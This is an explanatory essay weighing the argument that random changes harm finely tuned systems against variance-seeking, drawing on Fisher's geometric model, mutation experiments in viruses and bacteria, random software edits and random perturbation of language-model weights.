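# Robustness or variance: when to gamble on an outcome that needs several parameters to be right

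## What are the two arguments about random change?

Some outcomes are good only when several things are right at once. A camera, for example, takes a sharp picture only if every lens is in the right place. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, has two arguments about such outcomes that seem to support opposite choices.

The fragility argument is that a random change to a finely tuned outcome is more likely to harm it than help it, because the outcome has many ways to go wrong and few to go right. Anyone who values the outcome should therefore protect it from upheaval. The argument for variance-seeking is that someone who is losing has little to lose from a gamble, and so should take the option with the wider spread of results even if its average result is somewhat worse. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) applies this argument to sports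 teams. Against a much stronger opponent, a team's best strategy is sometimes one that "leads, on average, to a worse loss", because a team that can expect only to lose gains nothing by losing narrowly.

Each piece of advice sounds like common sense on its own. But when an outcome is both finely tuned and failing, it is hard to know which to follow, because both seem to apply.

### A machine with five dials

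Suppose a machine has five dials and does its job only when all five are set near their marks. Each dial is a parameter, an adjustable feature that the outcome depends on. A dial's miss is the distance between its setting and its mark. Its tolerance, w, is how large the miss can get before the machine performs much worse. The outcome value is what the owner gets from the machine, such as the number of units it makes in a day.

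Suppose a fitter sets the machine's five dials and gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A better fitter, who gets each dial right with probability 0.9, gets the whole machine working with probability of about 0.59. To get the machine working with probability 0.9, a fitter would need a probability of about 0.98 on every dial.

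Engineers apply the same multiplication to any system that stops when one part stops. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces it to the German V-1 missile programme of the Second World War and to Eric Pieruschka's theory that if one element survives with probability 1/x, n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x) to the power n. The formula is often called Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser.

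The multiplication assumes that the parts fail independently and that the first failure brings down the whole machine. NIST, the US standards institute, states both assumptions for this "series" model. Either can be false for a real machine. If the fitter gets all five dials right or all five wrong, depending on the day, the machine works with probability 0.8, and multiplying gives the wrong answer. If we know only that each dial is right with probability 0.8, and not how the dials are related, the machine's probability of working could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The second assumption matters about as much. If the machine could run with any four of its five dials right, it would work with probability 0.74, with the dials still independent.

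### Expected value, variance and expected utility

The expected value of an uncertain result is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a working machine is worth 1 and a failed one 0, the first fitter's machine has an expected value of 0.33, although no machine is ever worth 0.33. Variance measures how widely the possible results scatter around the expected value. It is the average of their squared distances from the expected value, again weighted by probability.

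The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2, and $300 with probability 0.3. The expected value is $180. The squared distances from the expected value average 7,600, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about $87.

An average in dollars need not settle what a person should choose, since a second hundred dollars may matter less than the first. Expected utility theory deals with this by giving each result a number, its utility, that represents how much the chooser values it, and then averaging the utilities:

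EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where each p is a probability and each u(x) the utility of a result. If someone's utility grows as the square root of money, the lottery above is worth the same to that person as a certain $170, which is $10 less than its expected value. The square root curve is concave: it bends downward, so spread lowers the average utility. On a convex curve, which bends upward, spread raises it.

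The probabilities can also describe a chooser's beliefs about the world. In an example from the same encyclopedia, a cook is deciding whether to add another egg to an omelet. A fresh egg would make the omelet large, a rotten one would ruin it, and leaving the egg out guarantees a small omelet. If the large omelet has utility 10, the small one 7 and the ruined one 0, the cook should add the egg only when the chance that it is fresh exceeds 0.7. According to the encyclopedia, expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, though it has serious rivals, some of which allow a kind of caution about risk that no utility curve can represent.

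### What "more variable" means

Variance is a single number, and it can mislead. Economists have a more exact notion, the mean-preserving spread, which basketball shots can illustrate. Skinner considers a team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots. Both kinds of shot yield one point on average, but the variance per attempt is 1 for the two-pointer and 2 for the three-pointer.

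The two-pointer scores 2 half the time and 0 the other half. It becomes the three-pointer if a third of the probability at 2 moves down to 0 and the other two thirds moves up to 3. This change widens the range of scores and is called a mean-preserving spread, because it moves probability from the middle to both sides in proportions that keep the mean fixed. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) define the spread using three points of the distribution. The older definition used four, and they show that either kind can be built from the other.

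The four-point version comes from Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, who asked when one uncertain quantity is "more variable" than another with the same mean. They listed four natural answers:

- it has the same distribution as the other quantity plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever the first quantity turns out to be;
- everyone with a concave utility curve prefers the other quantity, or at least does not prefer this one;
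- it has more weight in its tails;
- it has a greater variance.

Their main result is that the first three are equivalent, provided "more weight in the tails" can mean a sequence of mean-preserving spreads. The proof contained a mistake, which is easy to fix using the three-point definition. In the basketball case, the noise works like a fair bet on every two-pointer the team makes, in which it gains an extra point with probability 2/3 and loses both points with probability 1/3.

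Greater variance is not equivalent to the other definitions of greater risk. Let option A pay 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and let option B pay 5 or 13 with equal probability. Both average 9, but the variance of A is 9 and that of B is 16. A person who needs 5 to get through the week, and has no use for more, still does better with B, because B always pays at least 5 and A pays nothing one week in ten. That person's utility curve rises until 5 and is then flat, which makes it concave, so B cannot be a mean-preserving spread of A. Neither option is a spread of the other, and Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that many pairs with equal means are like this. Ranking by variance puts every such pair in order, but sometimes in an order that a cautious person would reject.

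They also point out that if a value curve bends upward in some places and downward in others, some mean-preserving spreads raise expected utility and others lower it. The machine's value curve bends both ways. It is nearly flat when a dial is far off, climbs steeply as the dial comes within tolerance, and levels out near the mark. Knowing that an option has more spread, even in the exact sense, is therefore not enough to tell whether the owner should want it.

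### Nudging, redrawing and choosing

People use "random change" to mean at least three different acts. Suppose each dial turns through 360 degrees and has a tolerance of 18 degrees on either side of its mark.

Nudging the machine means turning its dials slightly from their current settings, in random directions. The effect depends on those settings. If the nudge is 10 degrees, a dial that is 5 degrees off its correct setting stays within tolerance whichever way it turns. A dial that is 12 degrees off ends up either 2 or 22 degrees off, and one that is 90 degrees off is still useless. A nudge is a random change in the strict sense because its direction is chosen without regard to what would improve the machine.

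Redrawing means setting every dial afresh, regardless of its present position. If someone spins all five dials blindly, each has a one in ten chance of landing within tolerance, and the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. If the first fitter resets them instead, that chance is 0.33. Both methods are redraws, so "start again from scratch" is ambiguous unless someone specifies how the new settings are produced.

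An owner can choose an uncertain option without making random changes to the machine. The owner might choose between one firm that is sure to bring output to 40 units a day and another whose new design is equally likely to yield 80 or nothing. The second offer is a mean-preserving spread of the first, but the engineers behind it may know which way to turn each dial and be unsure only whether a new part will hold. Similarly, a basketball team that decides to shoot threes widens the spread of its score without making random changes to how it plays.

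The fragility argument applies to small random changes in the parameters and, with some adjustment, to picking new values at random. It works because, with many parameters, most directions of change lead away from the values that produce a good outcome. Variance-seeking is a rule for choosing among options, and it holds only under certain conditions on what the chooser values and what they must give up to gamble. Both arguments can therefore be correct. They conflict only when the gamble consists of changing the parameters at random, which has to be checked separately for each gamble.

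### How often a change helps, and by how much

Suppose a badly set machine makes 10 units a day, and a random turn of its dials has a 90% chance of lowering output to 5 and a 10% chance of raising it to 100. The turn usually does harm, but it raises expected output from 10 to 14.5. Now suppose a well-set machine makes 90 units a day, and a random turn has a 90% chance of raising output to 92 and a 10% chance of wrecking the machine, which then makes nothing. This turn usually helps, but it lowers expected output from 90 to 82.8.

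The invented figures illustrate that counting helpful and harmful changes leaves out their size. A biologist who finds that most mutations in a gene are harmful, or a programmer who finds that most random edits break the code, has measured how often change helps. To know how change affects the expected outcome, they would also need to know how much each change gains or loses.

Sometimes neither figure matters. Skinner and Goldman (2015) write in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* that the goal is to finish with a positive score difference, and that its size is irrelevant. Zero is then a threshold, a level that a result must reach to count as success, with little or no credit for near misses. The machine's owner also faces a threshold if a contract requires 50 units a day. The turn raises the bad machine's chance of meeting the contract from 0 to 0.1 and lowers the good machine's from 1 to 0.9.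 The good machine already met the contract without the turn, so the two extra units it gains nine times out of ten bring the owner no benefit.

### Robust systems and robust policies

A system is usually called robust if it stays good when its parameters shift, but the term needs more detail than that. Following the engineers David Alderson and John Doyle, *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) defines robustness as the insensitivity of some property of a system, or of a model of it, to a set of perturbations. To judge whether bacteria are robust, for example, we have to specify the species and its surroundings, the property of interest (such as growth or movement), the disturbances and a way to measure their effect. For the machine, a full statement might be that daily output stays above 80 when any dial turns by up to 10 degrees. A machine that meets this standard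 could still fail in a power cut.

A policy can also be called robust if it protects or increases the robustness of the system, as when an owner locks the dials or fits new ones with a wider tolerance. Statisticians and economists often use the word differently, calling a procedure robust if it still performs well when the real situation departs a little from the model behind it. *Robust Sequential Search* (2020) traces this usage to Peter Huber's work of the 1960s. For a choice of policy, later economists took it to mean performing nearly as well as the best policy would. A maintenance rule would be robust in Huber's sense if it worked almost as well as the best rule even when someone had painted the marks slightly in the wrong place. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008), which builds formal measures for changing systems, also separates its concepts of robustness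 from the one in decision theory.

Whether a system is robust is a separate question from whether its owner follows a robust policy. A machine with a tolerance of two degrees is fragile, but an owner who locks its dials is following a robust policy. Another owner may have a machine with wide tolerances and change its settings on a whim. A robust policy can also include accepting variance. Replacing a fragile machine with an untried model that has much wider tolerances is a gamble at the time of purchase, but if the new model works, later disturbances are less of a risk.

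## Why does a random change more often harm than help?

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave the fragility argument its geometric form in about a page of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Fisher wanted to know what it means to call an organism adapted. He thought the giraffe's long neck was too simple an example, because an organism fits its surroundings in many respects at once. He asked how likely a random mutation is to improve such a fit, and compared the organism to a microscope in focus. If someone shifts and twists every lens at random, a large disturbance has almost no chance of sharpening the image, but one far finer than any adjustment the maker would attempt should sharpen it about half the time.

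### One, two and three parameters

If each parameter has its own axis, the present state of the system is a point, and the best state is another point at a distance d from it. The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their parameters. A random change is a step of length r in a random direction, and it helps if it ends less than d from the best point.

A single parameter can change in only two directions. If a dial is 12 degrees off its mark, a random turn of less than 24 degrees has a one-half chance of bringing it closer. A longer turn never helps, because even in the right direction it overshoots and leaves the dial further off on the other side. The same limit applies to any number of parameters. A step longer than 2d, twice the distance to the best point, cannot end closer to that point, even if it heads straight for it.

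With two parameters, the states better than the present one lie inside a circle of radius d that is centred on the best point and passes through the present state. The possible results of the step form a second circle, of radius r, around the present state. Less than half of the second circle lies inside the first, because the first curves away from the present state on both sides. If r is half of d, the share is 42%. With three parameters the circles become spheres, and the chance of improvement is exactly ½(1 − r/2d), which is 37.5% for the same step. *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) quotes a passage from Fisher that gives the same formula, except that Fisher used d for the diameter of the sphere.

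### Many parameters

Let θ be the angle between the step and the straight line to the best point. By the law of cosines,

new distance² = d² − 2dr cos θ + r²

The last term, r², increases the squared distance to the optimum whatever the step's direction. The middle term depends on direction and is as likely to increase the squared distance as to reduce it. The step helps only if the middle term reduces the squared distance by more than r², which happens when cos θ is greater than r/2d. *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) gives the same condition for mutations: the beneficial part of a mutation, as a fraction of its total size, must exceed that total size divided by twice the distance to the optimum.

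As parameters are added, the penalty stays the same but the luck shrinks. The step has n perpendicular directions to divide its length among, and the squares of the parts must add up to r². The part along any one direction is therefore typically about r/√n. Only one of those directions leads to the best point. The others run sideways, and sideways movement takes the system further away. The luck then has a typical size of 2dr/√n, and the penalty is r√n/2d times as large. This ratio is the number of standard deviations of good luck that the step needs. In many dimensions the luck follows a normal distribution closely, so

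chance of improvement ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the simulations in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity*, the normal approximation becomes very good from about ten dimensions.

For a step half as long as the distance to the best point, the formula puts the chance of improvement at about 31% with 4 parameters, 11% with 25 and 0.6% with 100. (The approximation is inaccurate for as few as 4 parameters, where the exact figure is 34%.) Even the changes that succeed move mostly sideways. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) reports that the mutations natural selection keeps point towards the optimum in simple organisms, but get closer to being at right angles to it as organisms become more complex.

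Very small steps mostly avoid this problem. The penalty is proportional to the square of r and the luck to r itself, so as r shrinks, the penalty becomes negligible compared with the luck, and the chance of improvement approaches one half. A sphere looks flat from close up, so about half of all directions from a point on its surface lead inward.

Whether a step is short enough depends on the typical miss, which is the root mean square of the misses on all the parameters and equals d/√n. The quantity in the formula is the length of the whole step divided by twice the typical miss. Suppose a machine has 100 dials and each is 10 degrees off. A random change that turns each dial by about 5 degrees, half the typical miss, has a total length of 50 degrees, five times the typical miss, and helps only 0.6% of the time. The chance of helping rises to 31% at about 1 degree per dial and to 48% at a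 tenth of a degree.

Fisher also compared how much random changes gain and lose, using two imaginary processes, one that accumulates every improvement and one that accumulates every deterioration. When the step is a fifth of the typical miss, 46% of changes are improvements, but the destructive process is 28% more effective. When the step equals the typical miss, the destructive process is over three and a half times as effective. At twice the typical miss, nearly one change in six is an improvement, but the destructive process is 13 times as effective. The average result therefore worsens faster than one would expect from the chance of improvement alone.

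The same geometry applies to changes in the environment. If the best point moves and the organism doesn't, the distance between them changes just as it would if the organism had moved. A random change in the environment is therefore as dangerous to a well-adapted organism as a random change in the organism itself.

Comparisons between simple and complex systems depend on how the size of a mutation changes with the number of traits, n. Hwang, Park and Krug (2017), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, distinguish two assumptions. Under the first, the total step stays the same length, so each trait changes less as n grows. Under the second, each trait changes by the same amount, so the total step grows with √n. They describe the first as closer to Fisher's original but with less empirical support. In the 25-parameter case above, a random change helps 11% of the time. If the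 number of parameters rises to 100 and d stays the same, the chance falls to 0.6% under the first assumption and to about one in 3.5 million under the second.

The chance that a random change helps depends on the system's state as well as its complexity. If the 100 dials are each 50 degrees off instead of 10, the change that helped 0.6% of the time helps 31% of the time. Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, concludes that badly adapted organisms should have many more helpful mutations open to them, and experiments on microbes support this. But the penalty of r² does not depend on d. In the version of the model where the logarithm of fitness falls with squared distance, a random mutation has the same average effect on that logarithm at any distance from the optimum, and only the spread of effects grows with distance. So a random change is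 more likely to help a failing system, but its average effect on this scale is no better. On a different scale, such as units of output, the average can depend on how far the system is from its best state.

### What Kimura and Orr changed

Fisher concluded that adaptation must proceed by very small steps, because larger ones seldom help. In 1983 the population geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that a helpful mutation also has to survive. It begins in a single individual, which may die or leave no offspring for unrelated reasons. In the standard approximation, a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s spreads through the whole population with probability about 2s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98 times in 100.

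The smallest mutations help almost half the time but nearly always vanish. Large ones have a good chance of surviving if they help, but they rarely help. Kimura found that mutations of intermediate size therefore contribute most to adaptation. This contradicts Fisher's conclusion that the smallest steps matter most, but not the formula for the chance of improvement. Small improvements can be lost outside biology too. If a machine's output varies from day to day by much more than a small improvement adds, its owner may not notice the improvement and may undo it.

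The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr then calculated how fast a population approaches its optimum. In Orr's model, the speed depends on the chance that a mutation helps, the chance that a helpful mutation survives, and the distance that a surviving mutation covers. All three fall as the number of traits rises, so adaptation slows, an effect Orr named the "cost of complexity". For mutations of a given size, the speed falls at least in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of independent traits, so doubling the number of traits at least halves the speed.

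Having more traits slows adaptation much more than the chance of improvement alone would suggest, so Fisher got the direction of the effect right but underestimated its size. For a mutation half as long as the distance to the optimum, going from 25 traits to 100 cuts the chance of improvement by a factor of 17 and, by Orr's formula, the speed of adaptation by a factor of about 140.

Orr's results also give larger steps a bigger role than Fisher did. The mutation size that makes adaptation fastest is close to twice the typical miss, whatever the number of traits; *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* puts it at about 0.95 of that value. Only about 17% of mutations of that size are improvements. A population can still adapt fastest this way because selection removes most of the failures, but an owner who must keep the first result has no such filter. Orr also followed populations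 through many successive mutations and, as Tenaillon recounts, found that the effects of the mutations that spread are roughly exponentially distributed, with many small ones and a few large.

These results assume that the optimum stays still. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* confirms that complex organisms take smaller steps in that case, but finds that they take larger steps when the optimum moves. This is probably partly because a complex organism waits longer for a helpful mutation, and the optimum moves further away in the meantime.

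### The rarity of good states

The fragility argument can also be made without steps or distances. Suppose each of n parameters has a good window that covers a fraction f of its range, and the system works only if every parameter is inside its window. If all the parameters are reset independently and at random, the system works with probability fⁿ. In the example of spinning five dials blindly, f was one tenth, so the chance of success was 1 in 100,000.

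Good states can be rare even when the windows are wide. With 20 parameters and windows that cover half of each range, about one setting in a million works. With 100 parameters and windows that cover 90% of each range, about one in 38,000 works. For half of all settings to work with 100 parameters, each window would have to cover 99.3% of its range.

The formula also treats each parameter separately, so a system passes even if every parameter is at the edge of its window. If success depends instead on the total distance from the best point, the good states form a ball rather than a box and can be even rarer. In ten dimensions, the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills only 0.25% of it.

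Labourel, Bansept and McCandlish, in *Weakest link epistasis and the geometry of genetic load*, study a model that includes both rarity and small changes. Each trait has a score between 0 and 1, and the organism's fitness equals its lowest score. If a random genotype has n traits whose scores are independent and evenly distributed, the share of genotypes with fitness above t is (1 − t)ⁿ, the same volume formula as before. In the long run, extra traits widen the gap between the population's average fitness and the best possible by about as much as they do in Fisher's model.

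However, when the outcome depends only on the weakest of n traits, a mutation that affects a single random trait can help only if that trait is the weakest, which has probability 1/n. A mutation in any other trait has no effect unless it makes that trait the new weakest. Most small random changes may therefore do nothing, so a low rate of helpful changes does not imply a high rate of harmful ones.

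### Near a peak, or among rare good states

The two versions of the fragility argument have different premises and apply to different acts, though people often conflate them. The peak version applies to nudges and requires the present state to be close to a best point, relative to the size of the nudge. How common good states are elsewhere doesn't matter. The rarity version applies to redraws and requires good states to be a small share of all the states the draw could produce. The present state has no effect on the chance of ending up in a good one.

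A system can therefore satisfy one premise without the other. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes Fisher's model as a smooth landscape with a single peak, but real landscapes may have several. From the top of a low peak, every small step leads down, even if most of the landscape is higher. Small changes would harm a machine in that position, even though much better settings exist.

In the opposite case, good states are rare and the present state is not one of them. Suppose every dial on the five-dial machine is 150 degrees off its mark, where 180 is the maximum. Almost any blind spin would bring the machine closer to the correct setting overall, although only one spin in 100,000 would make it work. A redraw is more likely to harm than to help only if the present state is better than most of the states the draw might produce. When good states are rare, a redraw is unlikely to succeed,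 but a machine that already produces nothing loses no output if the new setting produces nothing either.

In the peak version, a nudge of a given size also helps more often when the parameters are far from their right values. This isn't true in the rarity version, where a redraw from the same distribution has the same chance of success however badly the system is doing.

### From "maybe big loss" to "definitely medium loss"

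In spring 2026 a post on the web forum LessWrong gave an informal version of the peak argument. In it, a traveller buys a watch on an alien planet and finds that it runs slightly slow. The traveller replaces a gear, removes a spring that seems to cause an irregularity, and sands an uneven disk into a perfect circle. Each repair makes sense by itself, but the watch ends up worse than before. The new gear's alloy expands differently in the heat, the spring was there to compensate for such expansion, and the uneven disk had allowed for the planet's elliptical orbit.

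The post concludes that any unplanned effects of changing an optimised thing will make it worse. Near the top of a mountain that curves downwards, a step away from the peak loses more height than a step towards it gains. In many dimensions, according to the post, "maybe big loss, maybe small win" becomes "definitely medium loss".

Fisher's geometry makes it possible to test this. Take a step half as long as the distance to the best point, and measure the loss by the rise in squared distance, as a percentage of its starting value. With one parameter, the squared distance either rises by 125% or falls by 75%, which is a fair example of a possible big loss and a possible smaller win. The average is a rise of 25%. More parameters leave that average alone and narrow the spread around it:

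| Parameters | Average rise in squared distance | Standard deviation | Chance of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 34% |
| 25 | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| 100 | 25% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 1% | practically zero |

The claim is correct for a step of this size. With 10,000 parameters, the squared distance will almost certainly rise by 22% to 28%. The result is "medium" in that it lies between the big loss and the small win, though a 25% rise is a smaller change than either. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses the same result for mutations of fixed length. Their effects are approximately normal, with an average loss that depends only on the length and a spread that narrows as the number of traits grows.

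Having many parameters does not by itself make a random change almost certain to harm. With 100 parameters and a step one fiftieth as long as the distance to the best point, the chance of improvement is 46%, close to a coin toss, and the spread of results is ten times the average loss. Loss is nearly certain only when the step is several times longer than the typical miss. At the exact peak the typical miss is zero, so every step is a loss, as the post says. Even slightly away from the peak, a small enough step is worth about as much as a fair bet.

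The result also depends on Fisher's assumption that every change affects every parameter. If a change adjusts only one parameter, in a random direction and by less than twice that parameter's distance from its best value, it helps half the time, even in a system with 10,000 parameters. The number of dimensions to use in the formula therefore depends on how far the real system departs from this assumption.

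The traveller's repairs were random only in their side effects, because the traveller knew which way to move the gear. Suppose a repair completely removes the miss on one parameter and also moves the other parameters in random directions. The repair lowers the squared distance by the square of the miss, and on average the side effects raise it by the square of their combined length. The repair therefore brings the system closer on average if that combined length is smaller than the miss. The post is right that unplanned effects make an optimised thing worse on average, but a change with such effects can still be worth making. Replacing a badly wrong gear can justify some disturbance to the rest of the watch, but if the gear is only slightly wrong, a very small disturbance is enough to cancel the benefit.

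## How often do random changes help in systems that have been measured?

Fisher's formula describes an idealised system in which every change affects every parameter. In a real organism, program or neural network, researchers can make random changes and count how many help.

### Mutations in viruses and single genes

In biology, the distribution of fitness effects describes how many new mutations raise an organism's fitness (its success at surviving and reproducing), how many lower it, and by how much. Researchers first estimated it indirectly, by relaxing natural selection on fruit flies, bacteria and yeast, letting mutations accumulate and measuring the decline in fitness. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, this work established the view that helpful mutations are rare, but the exact shape of the distribution remained unclear.

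A more direct method is to make mutations one at a time. For *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages*, researchers made 45 random single-letter changes to the genome of one virus and 42 to that of another. Nine of the first set (20%) and twelve of the second (29%) were lethal. Samples this small provide little information about helpful mutations, because if 1% of mutations help, a sample of 45 will usually contain none.

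Larger surveys can pick up the rare successes. *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps* reports how mutations in the dengue virus rose or fell in frequency in human and mosquito cells. Between 8% and 12% were lethal, 25–28% were harmful but not lethal, and only 0.5–1.5% were helpful. The other 60% or so had no effect distinguishable from zero. That group may include many tiny improvements, because very small changes should help almost half the time in Fisher's geometry. The 0.5–1.5% therefore includes only improvements large enough to detect.

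Deep mutational scans apply the same idea to a single gene. Researchers make nearly every possible single change to the gene, grow all the variants together, and use DNA sequencing to see which become more common. *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, a 2025 paper from the biologist Jianzhi Zhang's group, reanalysed existing scans and estimated that around 1% of mutations that alter the protein are helpful. Even this was far more than biologists had thought.

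### Bacteria over 50,000 generations

If better-tuned systems are harder to improve at random, the share of helpful mutations should fall as an organism adapts. Testing this requires the same organism at several stages of adaptation to the same surroundings, which the biologist Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment provides. Since 1988, the experiment has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in a medium where glucose is scarce, for more than 75,000 generations.

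Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, inserted a piece of DNA at random places in the genomes of bacteria from different generations of an evolution experiment. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. The team made over 100,000 distinct insertions, which disrupted more than 78% of the genes. They then grew the mutants together in the experiment's usual conditions and tracked which became more common, using insertions at harmless sites as the baseline.

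In one population, they compared the ancestor with its descendants after 2,000 and 15,000 generations:

| Generations | Gain in fitness | Helpful insertions | Harmful insertions | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8% | 20.5% | 72.7% |
| 2,000 | about 25% | 4.3% | 21.0% | 74.7% |
| 15,000 | about 50% | 3.2% | 19.6% | 77.2% |

The share of insertions that were helpful fell by more than half, while the share that were harmful hardly changed. Among insertions with a clear effect, harmful ones outnumbered helpful ones by three to one in the ancestor and by six to one after 15,000 generations. A second population, which had adapted through a different set of mutations, gave very similar results.

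This supports the prediction that tuning makes random improvement harder, but it differs from Fisher's model, in which no change is neutral and a change that stops helping must become harmful. In the bacteria, most mutations that stopped helping became neutral. Of the insertions that helped the ancestor, only 5.9% still helped at 2,000 generations, while 76.9% had no clear effect and 17.2% were harmful. As a group, they were statistically indistinguishable from a random sample of all insertions, so knowing that an insertion had helped the ancestor gave almost no indication of whether it would help 2,000 generations later.

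Couce and colleagues attribute much of this turnover to redundancy. Many helpful insertions in the ancestor fell in the same groups of neighbouring genes, which tend to serve the same cellular process. If switching off a wasteful process helps, disabling any one of several genes may be enough, and disabling a second then adds nothing. New opportunities replaced some of the old ones. Most insertions that helped at 2,000 generations had been neutral or harmful in the ancestor.

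The team also compared the ancestor with bacteria from ten of the twelve populations at 50,000 generations, excluding the other two because their measurements were unreliable. Helpful insertions made up 0.9% of the total in the ancestor and 0.5% in the evolved bacteria. These figures are lower than those in the table partly because this comparison counted only advantages of more than 3%. The share of helpful changes depends on how small an effect the researchers can detect, so it is safer to compare shares within an experiment than between experiments.

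The average effect of an insertion showed no consistent trend over the 50,000 generations. That fits the version of Fisher's model in which a random change does the same average harm, on a logarithmic scale, at any distance from the optimum. Other evidence suggests that better-adapted organisms can be more fragile. An earlier yeast study, which Couce and colleagues discuss, tested 91 insertions in strains that differed in fitness and found that harmful mutations did more damage in the fitter strains. In the *E. coli* populations, too, more genes became essential for survival than stopped being essential, when the team excluded one population that had duplicated large stretches of its genome.

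The experiment's main limitation is that it used insertions, which mostly disable genes, whereas natural mutations can also adjust what a gene does. Mutations that probably disabled genes made up more than half of the successful mutations early in Lenski's experiment, but only about a quarter in the long run. The insertions may therefore have missed a larger share of the helpful mutations available to well-adapted bacteria than of those available to the ancestor, in which case the real decline is smaller than the table shows.

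An experiment in the opposite direction makes it unlikely that this explains the whole pattern. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, kept virus populations so small that chance mattered more than selection in which mutants survived. Fitness fell and then levelled off. The most important change was a drastic rise in the rate of helpful mutations as the virus became less fit.

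### Random edits to software

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, ranging from short sorting routines to widely used tools such as the text-search program grep. Each variant had one edit, made only in code that the program's tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the variants still passed every test. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

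A pass means less when the tests are weak. When the team checked only that variants of a simple sorting program compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% passed, but only about a quarter passed when the tests checked the output. The large real-world programs had an average pass rate of 43.7% with tests that ran about 38% of their code on average, compared with 26.7% for the sorting programs, whose tests ran all of the code. Weak tests may therefore account for some of the measured robustness of the larger programs.

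But they cannot account for all of it. The team examined by hand 35 variants of the simple sorting program that had passed its tests, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Many had changed something irrelevant to the task, such as the spacing of the output or an internal variable that no longer affected the result. Others did redundant work. A specification usually leaves many details open, and a random edit that alters only those details does no harm.

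Passing the tests also doesn't show that an edit improved the program, because the original program passes them too. To look for helpful edits, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and wrote a hidden test for each bug. For each program, they then made 5,000 variants that passed the ordinary tests. On average, 18.8 of the 5,000 variants (about 0.4%) fixed a planted bug, and for three programs no variant did. Most random edits fail the ordinary tests, so only roughly 0.1% of all edits were helpful.

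Most of the fixes worked around the bug instead of removing it, with 88% changing code more than five lines away. Helpful edits were also easier to find in a worse program. When the team planted up to 15 bugs in one program, the number of different bugs that the variants fixed rose almost linearly with the number planted. Silander and colleagues found the same relationship in their virus, though the evidence here comes from a single program.

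### Random changes to neural networks

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that often run into the billions. Developers first set them by training the model to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and then usually adapt the model to particular tasks. Because there are so many weights, changing them at random might seem almost certain to do harm.

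In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 random versions of each model in a family ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, by adding a small random amount to every weight. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of versions that scored at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it rose from 8% to 60%.

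These shares include ties and versions that scored higher by luck. A version with exactly the same ability as the original could score slightly higher on a noisy test about half the time, so a figure of 64% is compatible with most of the changes being close to neutral. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the share of versions that beat the original by a clear margin also rose with model size.

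Larger models are generally better at these tasks, so better systems seem easier to improve at random, the reverse of the *E. coli* result. But this comparison is between models of different sizes, whereas Couce and colleagues followed the same lineages as they adapted. The purpose of the training also matters. Pretraining fits the weights to a wide range of text, and a model can be close to a peak for that purpose and still have room to improve on a narrower one, such as school maths. Gan and Isola found that the versions that improved most on one task tended to get worse on others.

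A smaller experiment in the same paper separates the effect of a network's size from the effect of its training. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue several kinds of curves, including waves and straight lines, and then tested randomly changed versions of it on a straight line. Some continued the line better than the original. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect at the task, and random changes could not improve it. In an untrained network, small random changes hardly affected the shape of the output, and good settings were far from the starting ones.

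### Selection after the random change

The most striking gains in *Neural Thickets* came from combining random changes with selection and voting. Gan and Isola made up to 5,000 random versions of a model, scored each on 200 practice examples, kept the best 50, and took the most common answer among those 50 as the final answer. This raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%. Using only the best version was substantially less effective. Some of the improvement was superficial, because it came from giving answers in the format that the marking program required.

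Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found they did not depend on changing the weights. They instead added random amounts to the scores the model uses to choose each next word or word fragment, then selected and voted as before. This raised accuracy on a set of harder maths problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they changed the weights with the same number of attempts. Asking the unchanged model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer, without selection, reached 77.7%. For strong models, most of the gain therefore came from voting among varied answers. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were often too unreliable for a vote to help.

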